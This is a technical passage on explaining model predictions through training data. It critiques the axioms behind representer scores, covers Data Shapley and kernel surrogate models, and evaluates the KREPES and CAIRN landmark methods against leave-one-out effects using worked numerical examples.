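Combined with the product form, this means f(x) = Σ α_i k(x_i, x), so the model must lie in the span of the kernel functions at the training points. Tsai and colleagues say this is typically the case, but it depends on the kernel. If the last-layer features of the training points span the whole feature space, every linear function of those features is in the span. A Gaussian kernel on the raw inputs is much more restrictive. Suppose a model outputs 1 everywhere and the training points are at 0, 1 and 3. With σ = 1, suitable weights can make the kernel sum equal 1 at those three points, but the sum is practically zero at x = 10.

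When the model lies outside the span, a surrogate f̂ can satisfy the axiom approximately, with error f(x) − f̂(x) at the test point x.

### What the axioms leave open

None of the five axioms involves the model's output. Multiplying random positive weights by a Gaussian kernel would give scores that satisfy all five, and so would assigning every training point a score of zero.

Adding the efficiency axiom rules out these two cases but still allows uninformative explanations. If a model is continuous and its output is always positive, such as a predicted probability, one such explanation divides each prediction equally among the n training points. The resulting score, f(x)/n, satisfies all six axioms and is the product of the kernel k(x, x_i) = f(x)f(x_i) and the weight α_i = 1/(n f(x_i)). With three training points and a prediction of 0.9, each point gets 0.3, whatever its label or location.

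For a fixed training set, the axioms also constrain scores away from the training points only weakly. Suppose two training points each have a self-score of 1 and a score of 0 for the other. Their scores elsewhere can be any continuous functions e_1(x) and e_2(x), because k(x, z) = e_1(x)e_1(z) + e_2(x)e_2(z) is a valid kernel that reproduces them with both weights equal to 1. The theorem's kernel therefore need not measure similarity in the ordinary sense.

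We therefore can't use the theorem to choose among the last-layer, tangent and influence kernels, or among the methods for computing the weights. But once a kernel is chosen, the efficiency axiom determines the weights if the model lies in the span of the kernel functions at the training points and the Gram matrix is invertible.

### Are the axioms compelling?

Scores for a tree ensemble can't satisfy the continuity axiom, because the ensemble's output jumps at every split and a sum of continuous scores can't jump. The leaf-based kernels of TREX violate the axiom for the same reason. The tangent kernel of a network with ReLU units can also jump where a unit switches on.

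Self-explanation and symmetric zero are not obvious requirements, because the true effects of removing a training point can violate both. Suppose a model averages the labels of the two training points nearest to the test point, and the training points at 0, 1 and 3 have labels 0, 1 and 5. Removing the point at 1 lowers the prediction at 3 from 3 to 2.5, but removing the point at 3 leaves the prediction at 1 unchanged. This violates symmetric zero, since both points affect the predictions at their own locations. If the last label is 1 instead of 5, removing the point at 1 violates self-explanation, because the prediction at 1 stays at 0.5 while the prediction at 3 falls from 1 to 0.5.

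The proof depends mainly on the cycle axiom, which Tsai and colleagues present as a generalization of symmetry and a kind of path independence. The axiom requires ratios of influence to multiply consistently. If A influences B twice as much as B influences A, and B influences C three times as much as C influences B, then A must influence C six times as much as C influences A. This requirement is natural if each training point has one overall strength that applies everywhere, but assuming that is close to assuming the conclusion.

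The axiom has some support in simple models. In kernel ridge regression with nλ held fixed, leave-one-out effects are also products, although their weights and kernel differ from those of the contributions. But TracIn adds up products from several checkpoints, and such sums generally violate the axiom. Suppose three points have weights of 2, 1 and 1 at the first checkpoint, where every pair has a similarity of 0.5. At the second checkpoint, all the weights are 1, and only points 1 and 2 are similar, again at 0.5. Multiplying the summed scores around the loop from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1 gives 1.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.375, while the reverse direction gives 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

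The inconsistency arises because the kernel changed during training, so a method that tracks the change can justifiably violate the axiom. The axioms are better read as the assumptions behind product scores than as a test that every good explanation should pass.

### Data Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, also start from axioms but value training points by their effect on performance. Let V(S) be the performance, such as accuracy on held-out cases, of a model trained on the subset S. A training point that never changes V gets zero, two points that always change it equally get the same value, and values for a sum of performance scores add up. Their Data Shapley value, borrowed from game theory, is

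value_i = C Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / binom(n − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over all subsets S that exclude point i, and binom(n − 1, |S|) is the number of these subsets that have the same size as S. With C = 1/n, every subset size gets equal weight and the values sum to V(all points) − V(no points).

Leave-one-out effects meet all three of Ghorbani and Zou's conditions as written, although Ghorbani and Zou claim that they don't and that only this formula does. Leave-one-out effects lack efficiency, since they generally don't sum to the total performance. The formula is unique only if efficiency is added as a condition.

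Because its values add over performance scores, Data Shapley can also explain a single prediction if V(S) is the output at x of a model trained on S. The table compares the two scores for the ridge example at x = 2, where the model is refitted on each subset with nλ = 0.5.

| Training point | Contribution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.061 | 0.022 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.337 |
| 3 | −0.436 | −0.401 |
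| Sum | −0.042 | −0.042 |

Each column adds up to the prediction. The contributions divide the output of one fitted model, while the Shapley values average what each point adds across many possible training sets.

That average takes a lot of computation, because n training points have 2ⁿ subsets. Ghorbani and Zou estimate it by adding the points in random orders and recording each change in performance, stopping once further additions barely change it. When they searched for mislabelled examples in three datasets, each with its own model, ranking points by Shapley value required the fewest inspections. Leave-one-out worked reasonably well for logistic regression but was close to random for the other two models. These results support averaging over subsets to find bad data, but they don't test explanations of single predictions.

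### What one number cannot express

Suppose two identical training points labelled +1 lie far from all the others. With nλ = 0.5, a ridge model outputs 0 at their location if neither is in the training set, 0.67 if one is, and 0.80 if both are. There are several reasonable scores for each point:

| Score | Each point | Sum for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of adding it when the other is absent | 0.67 | 1.33 |
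| Contribution in the full model | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Effect of removing it when the other is present | 0.13 | 0.27 |

The contributions add up to the right total for the pair, but 0.40 is not the effect of adding or removing either point alone. As the penalty approaches zero, each contribution approaches 0.5, while the effect of removing one point approaches zero. In that limit, each point affects the prediction only if the other is absent. The fitted weights account for the duplicate, but the scores don't show this dependence.

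This explains two seemingly conflicting complaints about additive scores. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) warns that they count near-duplicates twice, so choosing the top-ranked examples produces a redundant set. *Simfluence* (2023) warns that influence functions split credit among similar examples, so 100 examples of a common but essential fact could all rank below one example of something unique but less important. The first complaint applies to scores that measure the effect of adding a point to a set without its duplicate, and the second to scores that measure the effect of removing a point from a set with many duplicates of it.

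A group of training points can also have more influence than the sum of its members' individual influences. In an example from *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024), two points with large residuals have the greatest individual effects, but a different pair has the greatest joint effect. The points in that pair are similar and have high leverage, meaning they are unusual inputs that pull strongly on the fit. *ProxySPEX* (2025) reports both kinds of interaction in CIFAR-10, with redundancy among very similar training images and synergy between images of different classes.

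One remedy is to add a term for each pair of points. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) includes such terms in its second-order version, which needs one extra backward pass per training step. Explicit expansions quickly become impractical at higher orders, a difficulty that *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) also raises. A set of 1,000 points has 499,500 pairs but about 166 million triples.

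### Kernels that compare training sets

A kernel can represent interactions without listing them if it compares whole subsets of the training data. Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, use this idea for models trained on several tasks. A list s of ones and zeros records which tasks are included, and the similarity of two selections is

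k(s, s′) = exp(−γ‖s − s′‖²)

where ‖s − s′‖² is the number of tasks on which they differ. Kernel ridge regression then predicts the test loss from the selection. The representer theorem still applies, but each weight now belongs to a sampled selection instead of a training example.

The pair of duplicates shows what this gains over a linear surrogate, which gives each point a fixed coefficient. Fitted to all four subsets of the pair, a linear surrogate gives both points 0.40 and is off by 0.13 on every output. Its coefficients also depend on how often the sampled subsets include each point, and they fall to 0.19 if each point is included 90 per cent of the time. A kernel surrogate can fit all four outputs, and a point's score is then 0.67 when its duplicate is not in the subset and 0.13 when it is.

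Zhang and colleagues show that linear surrogates and influence functions nearly agree when interactions are weak. In a small classification task where this held, the two methods' scores had correlations of 0.98 and 0.97 with leave-one-out effects. Across the paper's main experiments, kernel surrogates had a 25 per cent higher correlation with leave-one-out effects than the earlier methods.

*Structured Kernel Surrogate Models for Multimodal Attribution* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to examples that combine several kinds of data, such as a satellite image of a road and a table of traffic figures. One kernel compares which examples are present in two training sets. A second compares which kinds of data each shared example retains, and the full similarity is their product. If two training sets differ in three examples, and two of their shared examples have an image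 in only one set, the similarity is exp(−3γ_1 − 2γ_2). The product is not a valid kernel for every choice of γ_1 and γ_2. With two kinds of data and γ_2 = 1, for instance, the paper's proof requires γ_1 to be at least about 0.33.

An image's score is the predicted test loss without it minus the predicted test loss with it, holding the rest of a chosen training set fixed. A positive score means keeping the image helps. The score can change when the rest of the training set changes, and a fixed weight multiplied by a fixed similarity cannot capture that change.

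The experiments measured how well each method ranked different training sets by test loss. On accident prediction in six US states, the rank correlations were 0.57 to 0.70 for the structured kernel, 0.24 to 0.58 for linear surrogates and 0.07 to 0.23 for influence functions. Linear surrogates are the fairer comparison, because they also learn from the losses of sampled training sets. When each method chose 20 per cent of the images to keep, accuracy with the structured kernel was on average 1.5 percentage points higher than with the best alternative in each state.

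These scores explain average test loss, so they can't replace contributions for explaining a single prediction. The same method could target the output at one test point instead, but it would then need a separate surrogate for each prediction, and every score would still depend on the training set chosen as the reference.

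## Scores for representations learned without labels

Every score so far has explained an output with a meaning of its own, such as the log-odds of a class. Many networks have no such output. In self-supervised learning, a network learns from unlabelled data by solving a task built from the data alone. For images, developers usually make two altered copies of each picture, called views, by cropping or recolouring it. The network turns each view into a vector of h numbers, called its representation, and training brings the representations of the two views closer together.

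The training objective also has to stop the network from giving every input the same vector. SimCLR trains the network to match each view with its partner among all the other views in a batch. Barlow Twins computes the matrix of correlations between the features of the first view and those of the second, and pushes it towards the identity matrix. VICReg penalises differences between the two views' vectors, features that hardly vary across inputs, and features that duplicate one another.

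Developers can later train a small classifier on the representations with relatively few labels. But a representation itself has no class score to divide among the training points, and a single coordinate is a poor substitute. SimCLR compares vectors only by the angles between them, so rotating all the representations together changes their coordinates but not the loss.

When there are no labels, one option is to explain how a case compares with chosen examples. In *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations* (2022), the user picks a group of examples, called the corpus, and a contrasting group, called the foil. The method then finds the input features that make a case's representation similar to the corpus and dissimilar to the foil.

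*Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (2022) explains a test point through training examples. It approximates the test point's representation as a weighted sum of training representations, f(x) ≈ Σ w_i(x) f(x_i), and uses w_i(x) as the score of training point i. This requires only the representations, but a training point's weight changes with the test point. Like the 2018 last-layer method, it takes the representations as given and can't show which examples shaped them.

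### From a frozen network to a kernel machine

Zarvandi, Timothy and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Self-Supervised Learning via Representer Landmarks and Nyström Approximation*, carry the product of weight and similarity over to self-supervised learning. Their method, KREPES, builds a kernel machine whose output is a vector:

f(x) = Σ k(x_l, x) A_l

Each point x_l in the sum has a list A_l of h coefficients, one for each coordinate of the representation.

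The kernel is the tangent kernel of the network, which is frozen after training. A network with several outputs has a separate gradient for each, so Zarvandi and colleagues attach a single output with random weights and use only its gradient. All h coordinates then share one similarity.

The coefficients come from training the kernel machine on the self-supervised objective, without using the network's representations as targets. As with the surrogate classifiers of Engel and colleagues, the network affects the kernel machine only through the kernel, so the two could give the same input quite different representations.

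### The Nyström approximation

A kernel machine over a million training points would need the similarity of every pair, which is 10¹² numbers. The Nyström approximation avoids this with a small set of m training points, called landmarks. It estimates the similarity of any two inputs from their similarities to the landmarks:

k(x, z) ≈ k_xᵀ K_mm⁻¹ k_z

Here k_x lists the similarities between x and the landmarks, and K_mm is the landmarks' Gram matrix. The formula replaces each feature vector with its projection onto the span of the landmarks' feature vectors. The approximation is exact if either input is a landmark and poor if both are unlike every landmark. If the landmarks in the earlier three-point ridge example are the points at 0 and 3, the point at 1 has an approximate similarity to itself of 0.38 instead of 1.

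KREPES uses 1,000 landmarks for most datasets and 2,000 for the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet. The sum includes both views of each landmark. One selection method, k-means++, starts with a random point and adds others one at a time, favouring points far from those already chosen. On MNIST with Barlow Twins, a classifier trained on the representations reached 97.4 per cent accuracy with k-means++ landmarks and 95.0 per cent with random ones. With VICReg, random landmarks did slightly better.

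### Starting coefficients and one step

The starting coefficients don't depend on the training objective. KREPES decomposes the landmarks' Gram matrix as K_mm ≈ UΛUᵀ, where Λ holds the h largest eigenvalues and U their eigenvectors, and sets

A_0 = UΛ^(−1/2)

This places each input according to its position along the kernel's principal components, the directions in feature space in which the landmarks vary most.

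The objective L then moves the coefficients once, by

ΔA = −(H + γI)⁻¹ ∇L(A_0)

where ∇L(A_0) is the gradient of the objective at the starting coefficients, H is a matrix of curvatures and γ is the damping. The formula treats the coefficients as one long vector. The true Hessian of a self-supervised objective can have negative eigenvalues, so Zarvandi and colleagues use the Gauss–Newton approximation, which can't. The Barlow Twins loss, for example, is a sum of squared errors r_j², and its exact Hessian is

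2 Σ (∇r_j ∇r_jᵀ + r_j ∇²r_j)

The Gauss–Newton matrix keeps only the first term. With 500,000 coefficients it would still have 2.5 × 10¹¹ entries, so KREPES computes the step with conjugate gradients, an iterative method that needs only products of H with vectors.

The step changes the representation of a test point x by

Δf(x) = Σ k(x_l, x) ΔA_l

plus a constant shift that belongs to no landmark. The score of landmark l is its similarity to the test point multiplied by the length of its coefficient change:

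score_l(x) = k(x_l, x) ‖ΔA_l‖

A landmark with a change of (0.3, 0.4) has a weight of 0.5, and if its similarity to the test point is 0.8, its score is 0.4.

### What the weight measures

Like an influence function, the KREPES step multiplies an inverse curvature matrix by a gradient, but it uses the gradient of the whole objective instead of the gradient associated with one training point. At a minimum of the objective, that gradient is zero, so a step from there would give every landmark a weight of zero, even though removing one could still change the model. Zarvandi and colleagues acknowledge that their aim differs from that of influence functions. The weight measures how far a step on the objective, computed on all the training data, moves a landmark's coefficients from their starting values.

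The score therefore depends on the starting coefficients as well as the final ones. Suppose a landmark ends with the coefficients (1, 0). Its weight is 0 if it started there and 1 if it started at (0, 0), although the final model is the same. The score also leaves out what the starting coefficients contribute to the representation. A landmark whose coefficients stay at (3, 0) throughout training has a score of zero for every test point, but it adds (1.5, 0) to the representation of a test point with a similarity of 0.5.

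Zarvandi and colleagues support their choice of start by comparing it with random starting coefficients. Their start gave higher accuracy in all nine comparisons, by 0.2 to 4.2 percentage points. This is a good reason to use it when taking a single step, but it doesn't make the starting map a neutral baseline for measuring the objective's effect.

### Lengths without directions

Suppose two landmarks have coefficient changes of (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and each has a similarity of 0.5 to the test point. Each landmark has a score of 0.5, but their contributions are (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0), so together they don't move the test point. When all the similarities are positive, the sum of the scores is at least the length of the total movement, and the two are equal only if every contribution points the same way.

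The loss of sign is easiest to see with a single output. In the three-point ridge example at x = 2, replacing each weight with its absolute value changes the negative point's contribution from −0.436 to +0.436 and the sum from −0.042 to 0.830, so the point that most lowers the output appears to raise it the most.

The KREPES weights are lengths, so they are never negative and avoid the conflict between negative weights and the irreducibility axiom. If the kernel is continuous, the scores satisfy all five of Tsai and colleagues' axioms, but they don't add up to the change they are meant to explain.

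The length is a reasonable summary of how far one landmark moves the test point by itself. A user can rank landmarks by length, but can't tell from the ranking whether the top ten reinforce one another or cancel out.

### Negative scores and repulsion

A tangent kernel can be negative, which makes the score negative too. Zarvandi and colleagues interpret negative scores as repulsion, in which the objective separates inputs that look alike but should be kept apart. In one of their CIFAR-10 examples, an aeroplane in dark silhouette against the sky has a negative score from a landmark showing a similar-looking bird. In another, landmarks showing deer in tall grass have strongly negative scores for a brown bird that is also in tall grass.

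The sign of the score depends only on the kernel, not on the direction in which the objective moved the landmark's coefficients. A negative score means that the network's gradients at the two inputs point in broadly opposite directions. With a Gaussian kernel, no score could be negative.

The score can be negative even when the landmark and test point move closer together. Suppose the landmark's representation starts at (−2, 0) and the test point's at (0, 0), and only this landmark's coefficients change, by (1, 0). If the landmark's similarity to itself is 1, its representation moves to (−1, 0). If its similarity to the test point is −0.5, the test point's representation moves to (−0.5, 0). The distance between them shrinks from 2 to 0.5, but the score is −0.5.

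Self-supervised training may still have caused the opposed gradients, since the kernel is computed from the trained network. Comparing the signs with those from the same network before training would test this. A more direct test of repulsion would measure whether the distance between landmark and test point grows during the step. Zarvandi and colleagues show that negative scores often connect distant clusters in the representation, but inputs with opposed gradients could easily lie far apart even if the step didn't move them apart.

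### Training points that cannot appear

The network learned from all the training data, but only landmarks can receive a score. With 1,000 landmarks for a dataset of about a million records, roughly one record in a thousand can appear in an explanation. An exact duplicate of the test point will be missing from the explanation unless the selection procedure picked it as a landmark.

Training points that aren't landmarks still enter the objective, and their effect shows up in the landmarks' coefficients. In the ridge example with landmarks at 0 and 3, fitting all three labels gives the landmark at 0 a weight of 0.89. Without the training point at 1, that weight would be 0.67. About a quarter of the landmark's weight therefore comes from the label of a neighbour that can't appear in the explanation. A high-scoring landmark is better understood as a representative of its region than as the training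 example responsible for the result.

### Scores for a chosen concept

Zarvandi and colleagues also define a score that keeps the direction. The user collects examples that show a concept and examples that don't, and trains a linear classifier to separate their representations. The vector v of length 1 that is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, on the side of the concept, serves as the concept's direction. The score of landmark l is then

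k(x_l, x) ⟨ΔA_l, v⟩

A positive score means the landmark moved the test point towards the concept. With v = (1, 0), the two landmarks that cancelled have scores of 0.5 and −0.5, which correctly sum to zero. The scores of all the landmarks add up to the total movement along v, apart from the constant shift.

KREPES, however, sums the contributions of only the few landmarks, usually five, with the highest directionless scores. This partial sum can have the opposite sign from the full sum. For example, if five landmarks contribute 0.1 each and the other 995 contribute −0.001 each, the top five sum to 0.5, but all 1,000 sum to −0.495.

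The paper's example is the concept "sea", defined by 500 sea photographs and 200 pictures of cats, dogs, horses, trucks and automobiles. Automobile landmarks tended to count against the concept, while aeroplane landmarks could count in its favour if the test image showed sea or a very blue sky. The effect of blue sky suggests that v partly represents open blue backgrounds. None of the contrasting classes would normally fill the picture with sky, so the classifier had few examples from which to learn to separate sky from sea. The method needs labelled examples of the concept, although the network learned without labels.

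### Do the top landmarks share the test point's class?

The main quantitative test of the directionless score uses labels that were not used to train the representation. For each test point, it measures the share of the top landmarks that are in the same class. The baseline picks the nearest landmarks by cosine similarity in the self-supervised representation. Adult is a census dataset for predicting income, and Covertype records forest types.

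| Top landmarks | Adult, KREPES | Adult, nearest | Covertype, KREPES | Covertype, nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.2% | 80.9% | 77.2% | 55.0% |
| 5 | 85.4% | 79.8% | 70.2% | 49.5% |
| 10 | 84.4% | 78.9% | 65.9% | 47.1% |
| 50 | 81.3% | 76.2% | 55.5% | 42.9% |

KREPES does better at every list length, by a wide margin on Covertype. The Adult figures are harder to judge because Adult has only two classes. If three quarters of the people belonged to one class, a method that always returned a landmark from that class would match 75 per cent of the time.

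The comparison also changes the kernel and the weights together, so the whole advantage could come from the kernel. A ranking by the tangent kernel alone, like the nearest-neighbour baseline for TREX, would show how much the coefficient changes add.

Agreement between classes measures relevance, which differs from influence. A program that looked up the test point's class and returned any landmark from it would score 100 per cent without explaining anything about the network. A landmark that strongly influenced a representation by pushing it away from the wrong cluster would count as an error.

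### Does the surrogate match the network?

Zarvandi and colleagues train one linear classifier on the network's representations and another on the surrogate's, then compare the two. The table gives the range over Barlow Twins, SimCLR and VICReg. It also includes the results of a deletion test. Higgs is a dataset from particle physics.

| Dataset | Surrogate's accuracy minus network's (points) | Kendall's τ | Confidence lost, top ten landmarks | Confidence lost, ten random landmarks |
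|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | +0.06 to +0.12 | 0.84 to 0.85 | 0.048 to 0.057 | 0.0002 to 0.0003 |
| Higgs | −0.10 to +0.25 | 0.78 | 0.046 to 0.058 | 0.0003 to 0.0004 |
| ImageNet | −0.39 to −0.24 | 0.79 to 0.80 | 0.045 to 0.058 | 0.0001 to 0.0002 |
| Covertype | −0.41 to +0.87 | 0.86 to 0.87 | 0.073 to 0.081 | 0.0002 to 0.0003 |
| CIFAR-10 | −1.10 to −0.38 | 0.88 | 0.067 to 0.080 | 0.0010 to 0.0012 |

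The accuracies are very close, and τ is similar to or higher than the values Engel and colleagues found for most of their supervised surrogates. But both classifiers learn from the same labels, which makes them agree even if their underlying representations differ. The scores explain an input's position in the representation, so a more direct test would check whether the input has the same neighbours in the surrogate as in the network.

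For the deletion test, Zarvandi and colleagues classify each test point by its 50 nearest neighbours in the network's representation. They then delete ten landmarks and measure how much the classifier's confidence drops. Deleting the top ten lowers confidence by about 60 to more than 400 times as much as deleting ten at random.

The ratio is large mainly because random deletion has almost no effect. The network is frozen, so deleting landmarks only removes them from the pool of possible neighbours. Even if that pool held just 1,000 points, ten random deletions would remove an average of only 0.5 of a test point's 50 neighbours. Suppose instead that 45 of the 50 neighbours belong to one class. If ten of those 45 are deleted and six of their replacements belong to the same class, confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.82, a loss as large as any in the table. If the top ten are picked separately for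 each test point, any method that finds close neighbours of the right class should produce a similar drop. Deleting the ten nearest neighbours would have been a more demanding control.

### Sources of error in the ranking

The landmark scores rest on several approximations, and a different random draw at any stage could change the ranking. Mukherjee, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Approximation for Interpretable Representer Landmarks*, a preprint from September 2026, measure how much. Their method, CAIRN, keeps the KREPES score but follows the error from four sources into the final list:

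- The random output that stands in for all of the network's outputs, called a head.
- The random compression of the gradients, which works much like the projections described earlier.
- The choice of landmarks.
- The fit that produces the coefficients.

The first source can be large. Take a table M whose entry in row a and column b is the inner product of output a's gradient at one input and output b's gradient at the other. With h random heads (h here counts heads, not coordinates), and before any compression, the variance of the estimated similarity, relative to its squared true value, is 2/(hr), where

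r = (sum of the diagonal of M)² / (sum of the squared entries of M)

after making M symmetric. In a small network with eight outputs, Mukherjee and colleagues found r = 7.9. A single head, as in KREPES, then has a typical error of 50 per cent of the similarity, and 16 heads reduce it to 13 per cent. If a network had 512 outputs and r were close to 512, one head would have an error of only about 6 per cent.

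The error is worst when the two inputs are similar according to some outputs and opposed according to others. Positive and negative diagonal entries then cancel, r becomes small, and the estimate can have the wrong sign. This adds to the doubt about repulsion, because only the sign of the estimate marks a KREPES score as repulsive.

Compression adds an error that more heads can't completely remove if they all share the same compression. Mukherjee and colleagues derive the exact variance of this error, and their result came within 4 per cent of their measurements. The standard bounds were off by a factor of up to 2.5.

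The fit depends on when the user stops the KREPES solver, even though the formula describes a single step. Mukherjee and colleagues reimplemented the solver and found that conjugate gradients never reached an accurate solution within 150 iterations. On MNIST, the step made both SimCLR and VICReg less accurate than they were with their starting coefficients. CAIRN replaces the step with Adam, a standard optimiser that takes many small steps, and runs 2.5 to 11.3 times faster. Its accuracy ranged from 0.31 points below that of KREPES to 3.14 points above.

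This replacement changes the meaning of the weight again. Adam rescales each coefficient's steps separately, which can change how far one landmark's coefficients move relative to another's. Mukherjee and colleagues warn against interpreting the result as a leave-one-out effect or as the response the KREPES step would give.

### Certifying the top of the list

A user who sees five landmarks would like to know whether the exact kernel would have produced the same five. CAIRN's first certificate addresses this for a fixed set of landmarks and coefficients. It draws new random heads and a new compression, estimates every score, and puts an interval around each estimate:

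ε_l = ‖ΔA_l‖ √(V_l / δ_l)

V_l is an upper bound on the variance of the similarity, and δ_l is the permitted probability of error for landmark l. The δ_l sum to at most δ. The interval widths come from Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the probability that an estimate misses its mean by more than ε by its variance divided by ε². CAIRN certifies the top K landmarks if each of their intervals lies entirely above those of all the other landmarks. An issued certificate is wrong with probability at most δ.

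Suppose three landmarks have scores of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10, each with a standard deviation of 0.01, and δ = 0.05 is split equally among them. Each interval extends 0.077 in both directions. The lower end of the first landmark's interval is 0.42 and the upper end of the second's is 0.38, so CAIRN certifies the first as the top landmark. If the standard deviation were 0.02, these intervals would overlap and CAIRN would not certify it.

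The required gap at the cut-off grows quickly with the number of landmarks. For three landmarks, each interval extends about 8 standard deviations either way. For 1,000 landmarks it extends 141, so the gap has to exceed 283 standard deviations. Because Chebyshev's inequality makes no assumption about the shape of the errors, the intervals are so wide that many stable lists will not be certified.

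A second certificate asks for more, because it also allows the coefficients to vary from one fit to the next. The score is then a product of two independent random quantities, the estimated similarity and the length of the coefficient change, and its variance is

Vω² + κ²τ² + Vτ²

where κ and V are the mean and variance of the similarity, and ω and τ² are the mean and variance of the length. More heads and less compression reduce V, which shrinks the first and third terms. The middle term stays the same. It sets a floor under the width of the intervals, and no improvement to the kernel can lower it.

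Mukherjee and colleagues illustrate the floor with a synthetic example of 64 points and 12 landmarks. The gap between the fifth and sixth scores was 0.000025, and the floor was 0.0007, or 28 times as large, so no kernel budget would be enough to certify the top five. The full interval was about 76 times the gap, and 83 to 89 per cent of the variance came from the kernel.

The overlapping intervals in that example prevent a certificate, but they don't show that the top five were unstable. On Adult and MNIST, Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the fit with different random seeds and compared the ten landmarks with the largest weights. The overlap between lists, measured as the number of landmarks that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either, was between 0.97 and 1.00. Two lists that differ in one member have an overlap of 0.82.

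These lists were almost identical, but the repetitions tested only the last of the four sources of error. CAIRN computes the kernels once for each dataset and method of choosing landmarks, then reuses them for every fit, so the random heads, the compression and the landmarks were the same each time. The lists also ranked landmarks by weight alone, so their overlap doesn't measure how stable the scores are for a particular test point, since those scores also depend on similarity.

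### Deletion inside the kernel sum

Like the KREPES deletion test, CAIRN's removes ten landmarks and measures the confidence of a classifier based on 50 nearest neighbours, without retraining the network. KREPES removes the landmarks from the set of possible neighbours and leaves every representation unchanged. CAIRN drops the landmarks' terms from the kernel sum, which moves the representations of the test points and of all their neighbours. CAIRN therefore tests what the surrogate's representation depends on, while KREPES tests which points lie nearby in the network's representation.

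The standard for passing is also higher, because deleting the ten landmarks with the largest weights must reduce confidence more than each of 20 random deletions does. The weights passed in two of six settings, Adult with SimCLR and Adult with VICReg, where deleting these landmarks reduced confidence 1.45 to 1.58 times as much as the most damaging random deletion. A random ranking would pass any one setting with probability 1/21, and two or more of the six with probability 0.03. So the weights probably carry some information about the surrogate, though the test couldn't detect it in most settings.

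A second set of results, based on 30 random deletions, differs from the first. The table shows the percentage of random deletions that did less damage than deleting the ten landmarks with the largest weights. The last column instead uses a ranking of landmarks by the size of their whole term in the kernel sum, including the starting coefficients.

| Setting | Weight, KREPES fit | Weight, CAIRN fit | Whole term, CAIRN fit |
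|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, Barlow Twins | 23 | 7 | 83 |
| Adult, SimCLR | 70 | 97 | 83 |
| Adult, VICReg | 57 | 0 | 83 |
| MNIST, Barlow Twins | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| MNIST, SimCLR | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| MNIST, VICReg | 73 | 90 | 100 |

Adult with VICReg passed the first test, but in this one every random deletion did at least as much damage as deleting the supposedly most influential landmarks. Barlow Twins and SimCLR on MNIST failed the first test but reach 100 in this one. The outcome evidently depends on details of the experiment, so the count of two passes in six could easily have been higher or lower.

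The last column never falls below 83, probably because deleting a landmark removes its whole coefficient, while the KREPES weight measures only the part that changed during fitting. A landmark with large starting coefficients can strongly affect the finished representation and still rank near the bottom by that weight.

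## What the score says about one prediction

The scores for one prediction show exactly how much each training point contributed to the fitted model's output, because they are the terms of the kernel sum. They give only a rough estimate of what the output would have been if a given point had never been in the data, because refitting without that point would change the other weights.

Scores based on removal have the opposite limitation. They describe what a model could have predicted without some examples, but it isn't clear how to rebuild the actual prediction from them, as Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021) point out in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*.

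### Contribution and leave-one-out effect

The ridge model with training points at 0, 1 and 3 shows how far the two answers can differ. The table gives both for the test point at x = 2, where the full model outputs −0.042. The model is refit after each removal, with nλ kept at 0.5.

| Training point | Label | Contribution | Output after removal | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | 0.061 | 0.000 | −0.042 |
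| 1 | +1 | 0.333 | −0.316 | 0.274 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.436 | 0.352 | −0.394 |
| Sum | | −0.042 | | −0.162 |

For the points at 1 and 3, the contribution roughly predicts the effect of removal. The point at 3 contributes −0.436, and removing it raises the output by 0.394. The point at 0 has a positive label, weight and similarity to the test point, so its contribution is positive, but removing it raises the output instead of lowering it.

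The reversal happens because the other weights change. In the full model, the point at 0 raises the output at 1, so a weight of only 0.550 is enough for the point at 1. Without the point at 0, that weight rises to 0.733, while the weight at 3 changes only slightly, from −0.720 to −0.733. At x = 2, removing the point at 0 lowers the output by 0.061, the larger weight at 1 raises it by 0.111, and the change in the weight at 3 lowers it by 0.008, for a net change of +0.042. The two remaining points are equally far from x = 2 and now have opposite weights, so the output is exactly 0.

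The same thing happens at x = 0.5 with the point at 3. Its contribution there is −0.032, but removing it lowers the output from 0.850 to 0.838.

### The exact effect in ridge regression

For kernel ridge regression, the leave-one-out effect has a formula that requires no refitting. Let G = (K + nλI)⁻¹, so that the weights are α = Gy. Now remove training point i, refit with the same nλ, and call the new weights α′, with α′_i = 0 for the missing point. The new weights satisfy every equation of the original system except the one for point i. Therefore

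(K + nλI) α′ = y + c e_i

where e_i has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and c is the amount by which that one equation fails. Multiplying both sides by G gives α′ = α + c G e_i. Because α′_i = 0, c must be −α_i / G_ii, and the change in the output at x is

f(x) − f_(−i)(x) = (α_i / G_ii) · [G k_x]_i

Here f_(−i) is the refitted model and k_x lists the similarities between x and the training points.

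The formula is again a number that belongs to the training point multiplied by a measure of similarity. Both factors differ from those in the contribution:

| Training point | Weight α_i | α_i / G_ii | Similarity k(x_i, 2) | [G k_x]_i at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.450 | 0.564 | 0.135 | −0.075 |
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.684 | 0.607 | 0.401 |
| 3 | −0.720 | −1.070 | 0.607 | 0.369 |

The first factor, α_i / G_ii, equals y_i − f_(−i)(x_i), the error the model makes at training point i when it hasn't been trained on that point. This follows from row i of the equation for α′, where the left side is the refitted model's output at x_i and the right side is y_i + c. The ordinary weight is proportional to the error that remains after training on that point.

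The second factor comes from Gaussian processes, which treat the unknown function as random and use k(x, z) as the covariance between its values at x and z. The ridge output is the average function once the labels are known, if the labels carry noise of variance nλ. Knowing the labels also reduces the covariance, to

k(x_i, x) − k_iᵀ G k_x

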